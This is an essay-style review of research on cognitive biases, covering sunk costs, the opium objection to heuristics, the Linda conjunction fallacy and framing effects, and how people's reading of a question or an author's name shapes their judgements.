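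Prospect theory also needs someone to supply the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman put a stage called framing before the calculation, in which a person forms a picture of the options and outcomes, and they admit that nobody has a formal theory of it. Suppose Maria's refit cost $50,000. If she has written that money off and counts from today, losing $1,000 this month would lower the value she feels by 982 units, while making $1,000 would raise it by only 437. If she still counts from before the refit, either result would change that value by about 540 units, and an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000 would look slightly better to her than stopping. This calculation illustrates Arkes and Blumer's mechanism, though it applies the formulae to sums much larger than the gambles of a few hundred dollars they were fitted to. Whether the mechanism applies to Maria depends on whether she has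 written the money off, which is a matter of how she construes her situation and can't be worked out from the formulae.

### The opium objection

In a play by Molière, a learned man explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a power to make people sleep. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, a reply to Kahneman and Tversky, Gigerenzer (1996) complains that much of their programme explains things in this way. In his view, when they say that people answer a question better in one form because that form makes the right answer "transparent", they only repeat that people answer it better. He also considers "representativeness" a one-word label that researchers can interpret as they like.

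The same objection applies to "sunk-cost bias". Using it to explain Maria's decision amounts to saying that she carried on because she tends to. This has some content because the label, like solubility in Davidson's example, rules out some other explanations, such as that she secretly expected trade to recover. But it does not explain what in Maria produced the decision, or why another shopkeeper with the same losses closed.

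Gigerenzer also argues that the heuristics explain too much. Psychologists attribute base-rate neglect to representativeness. In other experiments, people have given base rates too much weight, and psychologists can attribute that to anchoring, the habit of starting from a given number and adjusting too little. If the set of heuristics can explain either result, it doesn't predict which one will occur.

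Kahneman and Tversky reply that representativeness does not need to be defined in advance, because experimenters can measure it. In the ranking experiment, the rankings by resemblance were the measure, and the probability rankings had to match them for the explanation to hold. Kahneman and Tversky also compare their heuristics to the Gestalt rules of perception, such as the rule that we tend to group similar things together. Those rules have been useful for decades, although they do not predict how we will group the items in every display.

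The first reply answers part of the objection. Since we can measure resemblance separately from error, representativeness is more than a new name for the error. The comparison with Gestalt rules is a weaker reply, because making it means accepting that the programme cannot be used to predict in general which heuristic will operate when. Kahneman and Tversky themselves list conditions that make people use base rates more, such as giving them after the description or encouraging participants to think like statisticians. Researchers discovered these conditions one at a time, and the idea of judging by resemblance did not by itself imply them. Jason Collins compares the two sides claim by claim in his notes, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. He sympathises with Kahneman and Tversky on most points but thinks Gigerenzer is strongest on the missing process.

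The two sides also disagreed about the data. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had repeated the engineer and lawyer experiment with participants drawing the descriptions from an urn themselves, and he reports that base-rate neglect largely disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky point out that for all six informative descriptions in that study, the answers still missed the Bayesian result in the direction of resemblance, by between 6.6% and 15.5%. Both reports can be accurate, because drawing from the urn made the bias much smaller but left the kind of error that representativeness predicts.

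### The charge of a bias bias

Gigerenzer later accused his opponents of having a "bias bias", which Hortal (2025), in *Rationality wars*, explains as a tendency to overemphasise people's errors relative to formal models. Gigerenzer's evidence includes citation counts. In 1967 two psychologists reviewed 110 articles and concluded that the laws of statistics give a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. By 2020 that review had 479 citations, while Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article on biases had more than 15,000. Experimental methods had also changed. Tversky's earlier work with his supervisor gave each participant 1,000 trials with a physical random device, whereas the later experiments mostly put written questions to people who had no chance to learn.

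The citation counts reflect what researchers like to cite rather than how often people go wrong, and a popular finding can still be correct. The point about methods is more serious because it suggests that some biases come from the written question as much as from the person answering it. Kahneman and Tversky reply that experience does not remove every error. In experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman, ordinary people and clinical psychologists looked at patients' drawings paired with diagnoses. Both groups reported that paranoid patients drew peculiar eyes, although the cases contained no such pattern, and contrary data did little to change their minds.

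Nearly thirty years after the exchange, Gigerenzer still finds the process behind these heuristics nebulous. His own group instead writes heuristics as step-by-step rules. Someone following the rule called take-the-best, for example, compares two options on the most reliable clue, moves to the next clue only if the first does not separate them, and ignores everything else. A researcher who proposes such a rule commits to a particular answer in each case. In some tests the rule also predicts better than complex statistical models that use all the information, so ignoring information need not be an error. Gigerenzer also recalls Tversky saying publicly, after Gigerenzer's 1990 talk at Stanford, that he had no theory, only empirical generalisations. If so, Tversky was conceding much of the objection, but the account comes from his opponent.

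Hortal thinks that neither side can win, because they mean different things by "rational". One side measures judgements against logic and probability, and the other asks how well a way of judging works in its environment. He disagrees with the philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop, who suggest that the dispute is mostly exaggerated, and he recommends accepting several concepts of rationality, each with its own uses. This is a reasonable way to treat the quarrel over which judgements count as errors, but it does not settle whether a heuristic caused a given judgement. As Kahneman and Tversky say in a postscript, the patterns they found need explaining whether or not anyone calls them errors.

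### What would make the label a cause

Four kinds of evidence help to show that a bias causes behaviour. Researchers may find that strengthening or weakening the tendency changes the behaviour with it. The bias may correctly predict behaviour in tasks unlike the one in which researchers first found it. People who show the tendency strongly on one occasion may also show it strongly on others. Lastly, researchers may know the mechanism, at least in outline, and be able to check its steps separately.

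Evidence of stable differences between people matters most for explaining individuals. A tendency that everyone had to the same degree could still be a cause, but it could not explain why Maria stayed open when the owner next door closed. Tversky and Kahneman's study of students shows how hard such evidence is to get. The students priced six of the gambles again in a later session, and the average correlation between the two sets of prices was 0.55, so their answers were only moderately stable. A student's caution about likely gains also barely predicted the same student's caution about likely losses, so "She's a cautious person" would have been a poor explanation of most of their choices.

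Representativeness does fairly well by these standards. Giving people a personality sketch shifts them from base rates to resemblance, and removing it shifts them back. The heuristic also explains errors in quite different tasks, as with the clinicians and the drawings. Its mechanism is only partly known, because experimenters have measured the resemblance that people substitute for probability, but nobody has said exactly how people compute it or what makes them use it. The evidence is weakest about individuals, because many experiments compare one group's answers with another's. Kahneman and Tversky accept that when different people answer the two questions, no particular person has made an error.

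The sunk-cost bias is a weak explanation. Changing the price had a small or short-lived effect in the online and theatre experiments, and no effect in most field trials, which are the closest thing to new tasks. The students in the ski-trip questionnaire answered only once each, so we cannot tell from their answers whether the same people would honour sunk costs elsewhere. The candidate mechanism works only on someone who has not written the money off. Maria's friend can therefore point only to a weak tendency, and he needs separate evidence that it influenced her. He might look at what she did with other failed purchases, or at whether she stopped mentioning the refit once she began to think about closing.

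### A few beliefs behind many biases

In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* (2023), Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff suggest that psychologists have given separate names to many effects that share a source. They trace several well-known biases to a few basic beliefs, combined with one general tendency to process information in ways that fit what one already believes. This tendency affects what people notice, how they interpret it and what they remember.

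One of the beliefs is "I make correct assessments of the world". Someone who holds it will tend to conclude that a news report they disagree with is slanted. This would explain the hostile media bias, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute each think the same coverage favours the other side. The same belief would explain the bias blind spot, the habit of seeing biases in other people more readily than in oneself. Another belief, "I am good", would explain why people tend to rate themselves above average, credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures.

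If this is right, many bias explanations leave out half of the cause. The general tendency is still a bias, but it produces a particular error only in someone who has the relevant belief, and that belief makes the error understandable. A partisan who trusts her own judgement has a reason to distrust a reporter who contradicts it. The idea could also apply to Maria, although Oeberst and Imhoff do not discuss sunk costs. If she believes she is a good judge of business, she may take one busy Saturday as a sign that the refit is working and blame the quiet weeks on the weather. Her friend's explanation, bias, and her sister's, hope, would each describe part of the same process.

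Oeberst and Imhoff offer this as a model for discussion, and the opium objection applies to it too. If the only evidence that people believe "I am good" is that they take credit for their successes, the belief is another name for the bias. Researchers would need to measure the belief in some other way, or change it, and see whether the bias follows. This is possible in principle, since the model predicts that people who do not think well of themselves will show less of the self-serving bias. It also predicts that changing one belief will shift several biases at once, which would be hard to explain if each bias had its own cause.

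## Do people fail reasoning tests from bias, or because they read the question differently?

In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with rankings of occupations, participants may have taken "probable" to mean "fitting". If so, they may have given a competent answer to the question they thought the experimenter was asking. The same doubt applies to many of the best-known errors in the psychology of judgement. Participants interpret a test question as they would anything else said to them, partly by considering what the speaker chose to mention. An experimenter who marks answers against a norm assumes that participants understood the question as the norm requires.

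A heuristic and a misreading can produce the same answer. Someone using a heuristic tries to judge how probable something is but instead judges how well it fits the description, while someone who has misread the question thinks the experimenter is asking about fit. Clearer wording should prevent the misreading, but most people who use the heuristic should still use it. Researchers have therefore spent decades rewording a few short problems.

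### The Linda problem

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she worried about discrimination and social justice and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the longer statement.

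The norm is the conjunction rule, which says that two things together cannot be more probable than either alone. If ten women in a hundred like Linda are bank tellers, at most ten are feminist bank tellers. Psychologists call a judgement that breaks this rule the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by representativeness, meaning that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda does not resemble a typical bank teller, but she seems more like a feminist bank teller. When other students ranked the statements by resemblance alone, 85% of them placed the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.

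Participants who saw the two statements side by side may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. To test this, the experimenters asked a new group to rate each statement on a nine-point scale, a format that gives no reason to assume a contrast, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. They then reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was also an active feminist, and 57% still rated it lower than the longer one. When participants were offered $10 for a correct bet, 56% bet on the longer statement. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the longer statement higher on the rating scale.

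Both explanations seem partly right on these figures. The plainer versions cut the error rate from 85% to a little over half, so some of the original participants may well have misunderstood the question. But the plainer versions were not perfectly clear either. When different groups each rated one statement, adding "whether or not" raised the average rating for "bank teller" from 3.3 to 3.9, so some people probably took it as a hint that Linda leaned towards feminism.

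A study of doctors gave clearer evidence of error. Tversky and Kahneman asked hospital physicians about cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average, 91% ranked the two symptoms together as more probable than the paralysis alone, which is impossible. They hadn't misread the question. The instructions said that a patient could have several of the symptoms, and 60 of the 62 doctors who answered a question about this afterwards said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

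In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) attribute people's answers to the word "probable" instead. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners interpret a speaker's remarks by assuming they are relevant, a process called conversational inference. If the Linda question were about mathematical probability, nobody would need the description of Linda to answer it, because the conjunction rule holds for any woman. Participants who assume the description is relevant will therefore conclude that the experimenter wants to know how plausible each statement is, given that description.

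To test this, they gave the problem to 18 Munich students and then asked them to explain it to an imaginary person who did not know the word "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases of the word were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the conjunction rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. This shows that people use the word loosely, but that justifies fewer of the answers than it seems to. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", and it is no more possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. "Plausibility" is a better justification, because a detailed story can be more plausible than a bare one. The students also chose their paraphrases after answering, so they may have looked for a meaning that suited their answer.

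Hertwig and Gigerenzer ran a stronger test, in which they first asked participants how good an example Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. This question made her description relevant, and it would be odd for the experimenter to ask the same thing twice, so participants should then take "probable" to mean something other than "a good example". Errors fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among participants who were thinking aloud. But some people in the recordings gave an acceptable ranking for a bad reason. Of those who ranked the feminist bank teller last, 5 explained that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, while 7 thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

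Asking about numbers of people has an even larger effect. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many women like Linda would fit each statement, none broke the rule. They argue that "how many" has only a mathematical meaning. Tversky and Kahneman, who had found a smaller drop in violations in a problem about a health survey, thought that picturing a group of people makes it easier to see that one set contains the other. Both accounts predict the drop, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. About half of it may have another cause, because people break the rule less often when they estimate a number than when they rank statements.

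Bets separate the two explanations better, because what wins a bet doesn't depend on how people understand "probable". Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which someone would roll 20 times. Participants picked a sequence and could win $25 if it turned up. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter sequence turns up whenever the longer one does, so it was the better bet, but the longer one looks more like the work of a mostly green die. Nearly two thirds of participants bet on the longer sequence.

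Later experimenters tried to rule out the possible misreadings. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, added a third option, that the first statement is true and the second is not, so that participants had no reason to read the first statement alone as meaning this. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, offered bets and reminded participants that both events had to happen for the bet to pay. Many people still preferred the worse bet. Others had argued that "and" can mean "or", as when Tom invites "friends and colleagues" to a party and the invitation includes friends who are not colleagues. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, used their opponents' own procedure to check how participants understood the word, and their results contradicted the argument.

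Katya Tentori reviews these controls in *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?* and concludes that the early figures were inflated, but that people still make the error in more than half of judgements when the story is suitable and the wording careful. She also describes an experiment in which participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose the most probable of three statements, which were that O. is an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Almost everyone owns an umbrella, so that detail is more probable than the music lessons. Yet 83% of those who made the error chose the music lessons, which the degree supports. People seem to judge how strongly the evidence supports a statement when they mean to judge how probable it is. This explanation makes representativeness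 more precise and answers part of the opium objection, because it predicts which details will mislead people.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that participants with mild incentives committed the fallacy less often than those in the original study, and that the rate fell dramatically when they could consult one another in pairs or threes. A group might correct an error in reasoning or agree on what the question means, so the group result fits either explanation.

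In a large replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used wording that should have been the hardest to misread. They asked 1,032 people for numbers out of 100, with each person estimating only one category. On average, people guessed that 9.9 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and that 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists. Changing "and" to "and are", to rule out the "or" reading, made no difference. But a second character, the bohemian James, produced no such error, with average estimates of 18.4 Republicans and 15.2 Republicans and artists. The effect is real and occurs even without the word "probable", but it varies greatly with the story.

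Some recent evidence comes from a task that is hard to misread. One player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag of two blue and eight red. A team of two wins only if both draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag of eight blue and two red. The single player's chance is 20% and the team's is 16%, yet in an earlier study 29% of adults picked the team. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) found in three studies that adults who made more of these errors also made more errors on problems like Linda. Careless participants would do badly on both, so the correlation does not prove a shared heuristic. But it is hard to attribute all the Linda errors to people reading the question by the norms of ordinary conversation.

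### Six hundred lives

In a problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), a disease is expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In that group, 78% took the gamble.

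The two versions describe the same programmes, so this is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by a change in wording. The norm is that choices should not depend on how the options are worded. According to prospect theory, the choice reverses because "saved" makes the outcomes look like gains, which make people cautious, while "die" makes them look like losses, which make people take risks.

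The psychologist David Mandel noticed that people often use a number to mean "at least" that number. A man who says he has £20 for the taxi is not denying that he has £25. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the certain programme is better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average, and if "400 people will die" means at least 400, it is worse. Anyone who reads the numbers this way should choose as most participants did. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), Mandel reported that the effect vanished when the wording made the numbers exact and came back when the wording said "at least". Most people also said they read the ordinary wording as "at least".

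Another of Mandel's results fits this reading. Polonioli (2018), in *A Blind Spot in Research on Foreign Language Effects*, reports that the framing effect reversed when Mandel described the certain programme in full (200 saved and 400 not saved) but gave only half of the gamble. A one-third chance of saving 600 leaves open that some people will be saved in the other cases too, so the gamble looks better than it is. It looks worse than it is when described as a two-thirds chance that 600 will die, because some might die in the other cases too. Polonioli also uses the "at least" reading to question another finding, that framing effects shrink when people read the problem in a foreign language. Researchers have usually attributed this to weaker emotions, but foreign readers may miss some of what a native speaker would infer.

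Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin replied in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016). They used instructions, worked examples and repeated quizzes to teach participants that any number the problem leaves out is the remainder, so saving 200 of 600 means 400 die. Participants who learned this still showed strong framing effects. Reyna argues that people choose based on the gist of the options. On her account, the gist of the first version is saving some people against perhaps saving none, and the gist of the second is some people dying against perhaps nobody dying.

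Together, the experiments suggest that the "at least" reading can produce the framing effect, but that the effect can also occur without it. Mandel's result is a weaker defence of participants than it looks, because the word "exactly" draws attention to the numbers as well as fixing their meaning. The reply is limited too, since extensive training shows what people do once they have the arithmetic in mind, but it is weaker evidence of how many of the original participants had it in mind.

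Training about numbers also doesn't address another defence of people's reasoning, which is that they respond to information implied by a speaker's wording. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) describes an experiment by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie that starts with a full glass of water and an empty one on a table. The experimenter has someone pour water across until both hold the same amount, then asks them to move the "half-empty" one to the table's edge. The two glasses now look the same, but most people move the one that was full. "Half empty" and "half full" describe the same amount of water, but a speaker's choice between them gives the listener information about where the water was before. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

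A doctor's choice of words may also convey information. In a related experiment, 80% to 94% of participants chose to describe an operation by its survival rate when they knew that fewer patients survived without it. A patient who hears that 90% survive may reasonably guess that the operation improves survival, which the patient needs to know but the doctor has not said. Gigerenzer adds that a review of 40 medical framing studies, mostly on hypothetical choices, found a framing effect for surgery but none for medication or immunisation, and none in real decisions.

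It is less obvious what extra information the wording conveys in the disease problem, which already says that 600 people will die if nobody acts. Perhaps participants hear "200 will be saved" as a recommendation. If so, the framing effect should shrink when they learn that a coin toss picked the wording, since the choice would not reflect anyone's opinion. If it did not shrink, they would be responding to the words themselves.

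### Who wrote the description?

Participants in the engineer and lawyer experiment read that psychologists had interviewed and tested a group of 100 engineers and lawyers and then written descriptions of them. Kahneman and Tversky designed one description, of a capable and well-liked 30-year-old man named Dick, to fit both professions equally. Participants put the chance that Dick was an engineer at about 50%, whether the group had 30 engineers or 70. Because the description favored neither profession, they should have said 30% in the first case and 70% in the second. On the bias explanation, they judged by resemblance, and Dick resembles an engineer and a lawyer equally.

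One explanation is that participants follow the norms of conversation. If an experimenter gives them a description that psychologists wrote after testing a man, they assume it is worth using. Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and colleagues tested this in *Base Rates, Representativeness, and the Logic of Conversation* (1991). With 30 engineers in the group, participants who believed that a psychologist had written the description gave the man about a 76% chance of being an engineer. Those who believed that a computer had randomly assembled the same sentences from psychologists' files said about 40%, much closer to the base rate. Presenting the task as a problem in statistics instead of psychology also brought answers closer to the base rate.

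So who seems to be speaking, and in what role, affects how much people rely on a description. But this does not show that the first group neglected base rates or that the second used them. By Bayes' rule, 76% is the right answer for someone who thinks the description is about seven times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer, and 40% is right for someone who thinks it is about one and a half times as likely. A random selection of sentences may well deserve less trust. To detect base-rate neglect, an experimenter has to keep the description the same and change the number of engineers, as Kahneman and Tversky did.

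They had also warned people in their ranking experiment that such sketches were poor guides, but the warning made little difference. A conversational theorist could answer that an experimenter who provides a sketch, even one described as unreliable, still seems to expect people to use it. That is plausible, but it shows how easily the explanation can be adjusted to fit a result that counted against it.

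One way to test whether people are taking hints from the wording of a problem is to give them a task without a written description. In *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, Morais and Hertwig contrast the engineer problem with experiments from the 1960s in which people watched an experimenter draw poker chips from one of two bags, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. After each chip, people estimated which bag it was. They reasoned roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that they changed their minds too slowly and so gave the base rates too much weight, the opposite of the error in the engineer problem. But these participants could also practise and correct themselves, and Morais and Hertwig think that experience matters most.

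### Gambles without the risk

In the problems so far, researchers cited misreading to defend the participants, but in a recent dispute about prospect theory, they cite it to defend the theory. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes with money in them. In the lottery version, a computer would open one box at random and pay its contents. In the riskless version, which Oprea called a mirror, the payment was the average of all the boxes. If ten boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery is a 10% chance of $25 and the mirror is a certain $2.50.

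Anyone who understands a mirror should value it at its average. Yet people overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, just as they do with lotteries. They also showed something like loss aversion even where they could not lose. People who showed these patterns strongly with mirrors tended to show them strongly with lotteries too. Prospect theory attributes such patterns to how people feel about gains, losses and chances. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour comes instead from the difficulty of working out what a complicated object is worth.

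In 2025 several researchers asked whether participants had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed Oprea's data and pointed out that most participants had made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the instructions. Those who had made none valued the mirrors much closer to their true worth, but still showed the usual patterns with lotteries. On this reading, the patterns come from attitudes to risk after all, and they appeared with the mirrors because people thought the mirrors were risky.

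It is hard to settle this by excluding the people who made mistakes. Someone who finds the boxes confusing is likely both to fail the comprehension questions and to misjudge an average, so Oprea's explanation also predicts that the remaining participants would do better with mirrors. His explanation does not easily predict that these participants would still treat lotteries as prospect theory says. A cleaner test would let people play several mirrors and see that they are paid the same amount each time before valuing any more. If they still misvalued mirrors, it would be hard to argue that they were expecting a lottery.

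### Who decides what the question was?

Teppo Felin, Jan Koenderink and Joachim Krueger made the general case against the experimenters in *Rationality, Perception, and the All-Seeing Eye* (2017), arguing that no situation comes with its important features marked. Karl Popper once told a lecture audience to observe, expecting them to ask what they should observe. If someone died in that lecture hall, a detective could list cigar butts, text messages and wine stains forever without learning which mattered. People notice what bears on the question they have in mind. An experimenter who calls an answer wrong has assumed that his own question is the only one the situation raises, as if he had no point of view.

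Experimenters usually ask a question in words, and Dewey argues in *Arbitrating Norms for Reasoning Tasks* that the instructions of a well-designed task determine what counts as solving it, whatever participants are thinking. In one task, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and participants are asked what the ball costs. Most people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5, and nobody has proposed a reading on which 10 cents is right. Dewey separates solving the task from reasoning sensibly, so someone can fail the task without being irrational. Dewey's argument helps more with the bat and ball problem than with the Linda problem, where the dispute is about what the instructions mean.

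The psychologist Keith Stanovich replied to Felin's group in a collection of commentaries, *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017). He argued that critics can always excuse an error by calling it a lapse of attention, saying that the task was too much for the human brain, questioning the norm used to judge the answer, or claiming that the person was answering a different question. Kahneman had compared these excuses to a defence lawyer's kit of "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes". If one of them always works, no experiment could show that people reason badly.

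*Computational meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases* (Suomala and Kauttonen, 2023) treats confirmation bias and framing effects as features that any well-designed brain would have. One of its cases is an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies and each side became surer of its view. The defence is that people who distrust a study can reasonably discount it. That may be true, but it needs evidence of distrust other than the polarisation itself. Otherwise the construal is just another name for the result, as a bias can be. This problem also has a formal version, about what can be inferred from choices alone.

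Stanovich's remedy is to look at who gives which answer. If most people fail the Linda problem because they have sensibly inferred what the experimenter wants, people who score well on tests of cognitive ability should make that inference at least as often. If they give the textbook answer instead, it is more likely that the others made a mistake. Stanovich and Richard West found that students who avoided the conjunction fallacy had higher scores on university admission tests. Stanovich adds that people who reflect more on a problem are more likely to accept the textbook rule, and that once someone explains the rule they broke, most participants endorse it.

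The test can produce results that count against the experimenters, which is a point in its favour. Stanovich and West reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008) that many classic effects, including framing and sunk costs, hardly varied with ability when each participant saw only one version of a problem. By the original reasoning, this should make it more likely that participants were reading the problem in a sensible but different way. Stanovich and West instead explain that people who see only one version get no signal that their intuition conflicts with a rule, so even the able ones have no reason to override it. This may well be correct. But if a correlation with ability counts as evidence of error and the lack of one doesn't count against it, the test can only support the bias explanation.

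A deeper problem is that ability tests are also made of test questions. People who do well on them have learned to ignore details that would matter in ordinary conversation and to take "probable" in its mathematical sense, because examiners write that way. They may be better at interpreting test questions without being better at reasoning elsewhere. To separate these skills, researchers would need to check whether ability predicts errors as strongly on tasks like the poker chips, where there is little to interpret. Stanovich could reply that the distinction hardly matters, because people today often deal with insurers and officials who ignore the same details. That is a good reason to teach people the experimenter's reading, but it does not show that those who read the question differently were reasoning badly.

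Endorsement after the fact has a similar weakness. One participant who accepted the conjunction rule told Tversky and Kahneman, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." The explanation may have changed how this person understood the question. The doctors are better evidence for Stanovich. They had read the symptoms as the experimenters intended, and when another group of doctors learned of their errors on the same questionnaire, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

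Others do stand by their answers. In the same collection, the psychologist Barry Schwartz cites a study by Deborah Frisch, who showed people pairs of problems with the same structure but different wording. Most of those who had given different answers insisted, even when they saw both versions together, that the problems really were different. Schwartz's own example is a cinema-goer who sits through a bad film because they would regret wasting the ticket if they left. For that person, a paid ticket is different from a free one, because only the paid one would leave them with that regret. Someone who still thinks, while looking at the rule, that there could be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers can't point to a difference like this.

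## Do people act differently when the same situation means something else to them?

The rewording experiments left it unclear what question participants thought they were answering. A more direct approach is to keep the facts of a situation the same, change a name or an event to affect how people understand it, and see whether they act differently. Experimenters cannot change people's understanding directly, so they have to show, or assume, that the new name or event changed it.

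### Who wrote the passage?

In 1934 the psychologist Irving Lorge gave 50 short quotations about politics and economics to 99 unemployed adults working for New York City's relief bureau. They rated how much they agreed with each quotation and chose which of two people had written it. Two to four weeks later they rated the quotations again, with only the real author's name attached. Lorge had also asked how much they respected the political opinions of everyone named. Seventy-five participants credited Karl Marx with the statement that people with property and people without it "have ever formed two distinct classes", and 24 credited the real author, John Adams, the second president of the United States.

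When participants learned that they had picked the wrong author for a statement, their agreement with it tended to move in line with their opinion of the real author. If they respected the real author four points more on a five-point scale than the one they had picked, their agreement rose by almost one point on average. Lorge (1936) concluded that an author's prestige raises or lowers a statement's rating regardless of the statement's merits. This is a bias explanation, and it assumes that people should judge a statement by what it says.

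In *The Doctrine of Suggestion, Prestige and Imitation in Social Psychology* (Asch, 1948), the psychologist Solomon Asch compared two explanations of why people judge a statement differently when it is credited to a different author. According to the prestige thesis, people judge the same statement both times, and their regard for the author raises or lowers their judgement. A respected name should then help any statement, and its opposite just as much. According to the meaning thesis, which Asch defended, the name affects what people take the statement to say, so the second time they are judging a different claim. Asch described this as a change "in the object of judgment, rather than in the judgment of the object".

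Asch had two groups of students read a passage saying that the old capitalism of low wages and maximum profits had gone for good, and write down what it meant. One group thought the author was Harry Bridges, a well-known union leader, and the other thought it was Eric Johnston, president of the US Chamber of Commerce. The Bridges group mostly took the passage as a statement of what workers had won and would defend, and one student called it a prediction of the end of big business. The Johnston group took it as advice to businessmen that capitalism had to become more enlightened to survive. Six of the 35 students in the Johnston group doubted that he had written it, while nobody doubted that Bridges had. The students were evidently checking whether the words suited the speaker, which they would have no reason to do under the prestige thesis.

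In this study Asch changed only the name, and he knew how the students understood the passage because they had written it down. But he reports no ratings, so he had to infer that the new reading would change how far they agreed. A student who disliked unions might also have found the passage threatening because of that dislike, in which case prestige acted on the reading instead of the rating. Asch foresaw this objection and replied that we would then have to ask how the student came to dislike unions, which could again be explained by either of the two theses.

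He also reanalysed Lorge's figures. In 583 cases the participant respected the wrong author and the right one equally, so prestige could not have changed the rating. About half of these ratings changed anyway. Some of the changes may reflect new readings, but others probably occurred because people are inconsistent when they rate 50 statements twice. More usefully, Asch compared quotations. One passage, on whether workers in some countries might achieve a revolution peacefully, could have been by Marx or by the American politician William Jennings Bryan. For that passage, changes in agreement closely followed changes in respect for the author, with a correlation of 0.71. Another passage, by the communist leader Earl Browder, attacked a "small parasitic capitalistic class". Its meaning was plain whoever had written it, and the correlation was 0.01.

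The meaning thesis, unlike the prestige thesis, predicts this difference. But Asch chose three quotations from each end of the list and looked for the difference afterwards. One of the three that people judged differently depending on the author, about how capital shortens workers' lives, does not seem very ambiguous.

A psychologist who looks for causes could accept Asch's results, because in Asch's account the name causes a reading and the reading causes a judgement. Asch objected to a mechanism that left out the reading. He did not claim that people's readings are accurate or free of bias, and he allowed that prestige in Lorge's sense might exist elsewhere.

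People can also reinterpret the task itself. In an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, students ranked 16 prose passages by literary quality, each under a famous author's name. Robert Louis Stevenson had written all of them, and Sherif had picked passages of about equal merit. The rankings still partly followed the students' opinions of the named authors, with average correlations between 0.30 and 0.53. Sherif concluded that prestige had changed their literary judgement. Asch suggested that the students trusted the experimenter, could find no real differences, and so began asking themselves which passages they were expected to like. If so, they may not have changed their minds about the prose. Asch admitted that this was a guess that needed testing.

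### Warm, cold and proud

Asch had already made a similar argument about people in *Forming Impressions of Personality* (Asch, 1946). He read students a list of an imaginary person's traits, including "intelligent", "industrious" and "cautious". The list also contained "warm" for some students and "cold" for others. Those who heard "warm" were far more likely to think the person generous. Asch argued that the traits affect one another's meaning, so that intelligence, for instance, seems calculating in a cold person.

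Norman Anderson, a psychologist who built mathematical models of judgement, proposed that each trait keeps a fixed value and that people average the values. Birnbaum (1972) illustrates the idea by asking how immoral it is both to pocket a tip left for a waitress and to poison a neighbour's barking dog. If people rate the immorality of pocketing the tip at 4 out of 10 and of poisoning the dog at 10, Anderson's model predicts a rating of 7 for doing both, assuming the acts have equal weight. Someone who did both would therefore be judged less immoral than someone who only poisoned the dog.

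Supporters of Asch looked for evidence that a trait's meaning changes with the traits around it. David Hamilton and Mark Zanna (1974) found that people took a word like "proud" to mean something closer to "confident" when the other traits were good, and closer to "conceited" when they were bad. Anderson's side replied that this was a halo effect. In their view, people averaged the traits into an overall impression, and when the experimenter then asked about one trait, their answer leaned towards that impression. Thomas Ostrom (1977), reviewing the dispute, argued that both theories were too loosely specified for any experiment to decide between them.

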